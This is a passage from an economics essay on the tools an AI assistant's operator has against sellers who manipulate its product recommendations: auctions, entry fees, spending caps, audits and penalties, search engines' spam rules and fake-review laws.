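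## Fees, audits and penalties

Changes to the score make manipulation less productive. An operator can also charge sellers for a place or for entry, or punish those it catches manipulating the score.

### Selling the place

Unlike spending on rewrites, a payment to the operator isn't used up. In the earlier example, the recommendation is worth $1 million to seller A and $600,000 to seller B. If the operator sells it in a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each seller does best to bid exactly what the recommendation is worth to it. A wins and pays $600,000.

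| | All-pay manipulation contest | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| A's average profit | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| B's average profit | $0 | $0 |
| Operator's revenue | $0 | $600,000 |
| Resources used up | $480,000 | $0 |
| How often B wins | 30% | Never |

The sellers do equally well either way. Of the operator's $600,000, the sellers would otherwise have spent $480,000 on manipulation, and the other $120,000 comes from always giving the place to the seller that values it most.

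The comparison also holds for ten sellers who know only their own values, which are spread evenly between zero and $1 million. On average, they pay a total of about $818,000 in the auction and spend the same total in the all-pay contest. This follows from the revenue equivalence theorem, a standard result in auction theory.

But the saving depends on the auction replacing the contest. If the assistant keeps an unpaid recommendation beside the sponsored one, sellers will keep competing for it. In the Tullock lottery with ten sellers, if the sponsored place takes 30% of the unpaid one's value, spending on manipulation falls from $900,000 to $630,000. If the sponsored place only brings in extra sales, that spending doesn't fall.

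Companies can also compete for the operator's revenue. Krueger made this point about bribes, and the prospect of advertising income similarly gives companies a reason to spend heavily on making their assistant the one people use, though some of that spending produces better assistants.

### Advertising in AI answers in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October 21, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ads appear below the answer, and a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" selects them, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*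 (2026) that ads do not influence answers. If it keeps that promise, sellers can't buy the recommendation itself and will keep competing for it.

Google has moved closer to selling the places that businesses compete for in AI answers. It runs ads above, below and inside AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and chooses them with its existing ad auction, according to *About ads and AI Overviews*. In May 2026 it announced a test of "Highlighted Answers", paid entries within the lists of recommendations in its chatbot-style AI Mode. These entries carry a "Sponsored" label, according to Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). In October, Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries, according to Sood's *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (2026).

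When an auction weights bids by relevance, the highest bidder doesn't always win. In Berman and Katona's description of search engine auctions, an ad's score is its bid per click times the share of viewers expected to click. Suppose A bids $3 and 2% of viewers would click on its ad, while B bids $4 and 1% would click. A wins because its score is 6 cents per view and B's is 4 cents. A pays $2 a click, just enough to match B's score. But OpenAI judges relevance partly from an ad's title, text and landing page, so some of the competition to optimize for the evaluator returns, because advertisers can rewrite all three to raise their relevance ratings.

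### Objections to paid places

An operator that sells ads may gain from worse unpaid results. In Berman and Katona's model, the search engine earns money only if the worse of two sites holds the unpaid link, because the better site then has to buy the ad. If the ad costs $200,000, the engine earns $50,000 on average when its unpaid ranking is right 75% of the time, and $100,000 when it is right half the time. Berman and Katona cite earlier work by Alexander White and Greg Taylor on the same conflict of interest.

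Expensive ads can also increase manipulation, because the better site optimizes to avoid paying for one. When the engine raises its minimum ad price, that site spends more on optimization, and beyond a certain point the engine's revenue falls.

But the risk of losing users can discourage an AI answer engine from showing ads. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, find that an engine should show an ad only if the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer. Suppose an ad earns 5 cents, a user is worth $100 in future revenue, and seeing the ad lowers the user's chance of staying by 0.04 percentage points. The ad costs 4 cents in future revenue, so the engine shows it. If a good rival doubles that drop, the cost rises to 8 cents and the engine leaves the ad out. The model assumes that ads drive users away, though, and users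 can notice an ad much more easily than a slightly worse recommendation.

Google has a reason to sell more ads in AI answers. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew more slowly for a second quarter in a row, partly because AI Mode earns less. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two weeks later, one AI Mode answer contained four sponsored placements. This is evidence that advertising increased, but it doesn't show that unpaid results got worse.

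A second objection is that rich sellers win auctions. They also have an advantage in manipulation, where a small company has to pay before it knows whether the work will succeed. Pay-per-click ads spread the cost over time. The larger problem is that auctions favor sellers with high profit margins. OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3–$5 per click. At $4 per click, a headphone maker that earns $20 a pair needs at least one click in five to lead to a sale to break even, while a maker of flimsy headphones that earns $60 a pair needs only one in fifteen.

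Users may also stop trusting an assistant that takes money from sellers. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures, and the ads had been running for less than two months. Google says that people click on ads in AI Mode about as often as on regular product results, according to Sood, but this could be because they find the ads useful or because they don't notice the labels. Lost trust could be hard to win back. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, an engine that started with many ads and later removed them did not catch up with one that had never shown any.

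### Entry fees

An operator can keep the contest but charge sellers to enter it. With free entry and r = 1, sellers keep entering until effort and entry costs together equal the prize. A fee doesn't change that total, but part of it goes to the operator. The table assumes a $1 million prize and $10,000 of other entry costs per seller.

| Fee per seller | Sellers | Spending on effort | Other entry costs | Fees received by the operator | Resources used up |
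|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| $30,000 | 5 | $800,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| $240,000 | 2 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $480,000 | $520,000 |

The fee has to be money, because an application form that took $30,000 worth of work would also reduce the field to five sellers, but they would still use up the whole $1 million. Capping the field at five without a fee would leave those sellers a combined profit of $150,000, so sellers would compete for the places. A $30,000 fee from each seller would collect exactly that profit.

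A fee per submission can save much more. In the *Search Contests* model, ten sellers together spend as much as the prize is worth on testing drafts, whatever each draft costs. If the prize is $1 million and each draft costs $1 to produce and test, they go through a million drafts. If the operator adds a $99 fee per draft, they go through only 10,000, which use up $10,000 worth of resources, and the other $990,000 goes to the operator. This works only if sellers can't test their drafts more cheaply on a similar model elsewhere. Honest sellers also have to pay the fee when they correct a price or add a repair record.

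Fees keep out sellers who expect low profits, even if their products are good. A newcomer with excellent headphones but few reviews might expect to win $20,000 more than it spends on effort. It would enter if its other costs were $10,000, but not if it also had to pay a $30,000 fee, and shoppers would never learn how good its headphones were. An operator could refund the fee to sellers whose products turn out to have few returns. The newcomer would still have to raise the $30,000, but would need it only temporarily.

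### How a cap on spending can raise total spending

Limiting each seller's budget can increase waste instead of reducing it. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows this for an all-pay auction between unequal rivals. Without a cap, A and B spend $480,000 in total, and B stays out 40% of the time because A can outspend it. If neither may spend more than $290,000, B can match A's highest possible budget, win the place 50% of the time instead of 30%, and keep $10,000 on average. Both therefore always spend the full $290,000, for a total of $580,000.

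Caps between $300,000 and $600,000 leave average total spending unchanged in this example, and only caps below $240,000 reduce it. With a $100,000 cap, the sellers would spend $200,000 between them. An operator that doesn't know how much each seller values the place should therefore set a very low cap or none.

The danger that a cap will raise total spending depends on the evaluator being decisive. In the Tullock lottery with r = 1, the same two sellers spend $375,000 in total without a cap. Limiting each to $200,000 lowers the total to about $346,000, and tighter caps lower it further.

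A cap is hard to enforce because the operator can't see what sellers spend. The operator can limit the number of submissions, as Singh and colleagues recommended for private tests on Arena, but sellers can then put more work into each one.

### When a penalty deters manipulation

Suppose manipulation costs c and raises a seller's chance of winning by Δ. The seller gets caught with probability p and then pays a penalty L. It does better to stay honest if

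pL > ΔV − c

In the headphone lottery, the first seller to rewrite its listing spends $30,000 and gains about $82,000 in expected winnings, a net gain of $52,000. If the operator catches 5% of manipulators, the penalty has to exceed about $1.04 million to deter that seller. If an AI tool cuts the cost of a rewrite to $1,000, the penalty has to exceed about $1.62 million. A weaker penalty still reduces manipulation, because each additional manipulator makes rewriting less rewarding for the next. With an expected penalty of $30,000, five of the ten sellers rewrite instead of all ten. Penalties also raise the cost of manipulation, which makes voluntary restraint easier to sustain in Hu's model.

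Taking away the recommendation is a much milder punishment than a fine. If that is all a manipulator loses, manipulation is still profitable unless the operator catches it at least 28.5% of the time. However, the operator needs to audit only the winner, because the other nine sellers have no recommendation to lose. Permanent exclusion is harsher, except for sellers that can return under a new name. The operator could require a deposit from such sellers and keep it if it catches them manipulating.

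### False accusations and the cost of checking

Real audits also catch innocent sellers. Suppose the operator audits each seller with probability a. An audit convicts a manipulator with probability d and an honest seller with probability e. Honesty now carries an expected penalty too, so what deters manipulation is the difference:

a(d − e)L > ΔV − c

If the penalty is only just large enough, an honest seller's expected penalty, aeL, equals

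(ΔV − c) · e/(d − e)

Neither the audit rate nor the size of the penalty appears in this formula, so harsher penalties allow fewer audits but don't change an honest seller's average loss. Only more accurate audits reduce it. With d = 50% and e = 10%, each honest headphone seller loses about $13,000 on average. If the rate of false convictions falls to 1%, the loss falls to about $1,100. If the penalty deters all cheating, everyone who is still penalized is innocent. A fine transfers their money to someone else, while exclusion deprives shoppers of a good product.

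Audits use up resources, which is an argument for making them rare and the penalties large. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about crime in 1968. With the same error rates (50% and 10%), the operator needs to audit only 10% of sellers if it can impose a penalty of $1.3 million. At $5,000 an audit, that costs an average of $5,000 per contest. If each seller has only $200,000 to lose, the operator has to audit 65% of them, at a cost of about $32,000. Both amounts are far less than the $300,000 that the ten sellers would spend on rewriting.

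*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) examines whom to audit when there aren't enough audits for everyone. An agency scores people using facts they report about themselves. If everyone above a fixed score gets the benefit, the best policy is to give everyone who could have gained by lying the same chance of being audited. Uneven auditing would make some lies safer than others, and people would choose those. However, working out who could have gained can be difficult. When the benefit is scarce, as with a single recommendation, the problem is harder because whether someone gains by lying also depends on what everyone else reports. The paper gives an approximately optimal policy for that case.

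Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023) add a choice between lying and real improvement in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*. Audits make lying less attractive, which can push people toward improvement. They also find that a self-interested agency may be willing to spend a considerable part of its audit budget on subsidizing improvement.

Both papers concern facts that an audit can check. An assistant's operator can test whether a battery lasts eight hours, but not whether a seller chose a true sentence to inform shoppers or to influence the model. Audits therefore work much better against false claims and fake reviews than against flattering descriptions.

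### Search engines' spam rules

Google now defines spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google added this wording on May 15, 2026, to clarify that its existing rules covered AI answers, and created no new rules. The rules also forbid mass-producing pages mainly to influence AI answers, according to Google's guidance for website owners. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, who can take "manual action" against a site. Offenders may rank lower, so the main penalty is lost traffic rather than a fine.

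In October, Google widened the rules again to cover a new category of spam that users post on other people's sites, according to *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026). Demoting a forum for such posts punishes its owner and gives the owner a reason to remove them, but the seller that planted them can move to another forum.

Evidence on enforcement is thin. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* that some search consultants noticed more manual actions in the fall of 2026, but their impressions don't give a detection rate. One common tactic is to publish a list of the best products in a category with one's own product first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis by the search consultant Lily Ray in which AI Overviews cited such lists 38% less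 often. Of the AI answers that did use such a list, 83% didn't mention the brand that published it, so a brand could pay for a page that helped its rivals. The fall in citations might come from penalties or from a change in how Google picks sources, and either would make the tactic less profitable.

### Laws on fake reviews

Governments can impose penalties that still apply after a seller's account is closed. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, which took effect in October 2024, bans writing, buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Courts can impose civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate, on businesses that knowingly break the rule. If each fake review counts as one violation and earns a seller $500, a 1% chance of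 the maximum penalty is enough to deter the seller. In December 2025 the commission sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The law also requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent fake ones, so the companies that hold the data on reviewers are responsible for auditing.

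Changes to the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive have banned submitting or commissioning false reviews since May 2022. A business that says its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check that they do. National authorities enforce the directive, and for widespread cross-border violations the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. The same changes ban search results that hide paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking, so an operator that sells a place in its recommendations must tell shoppers.
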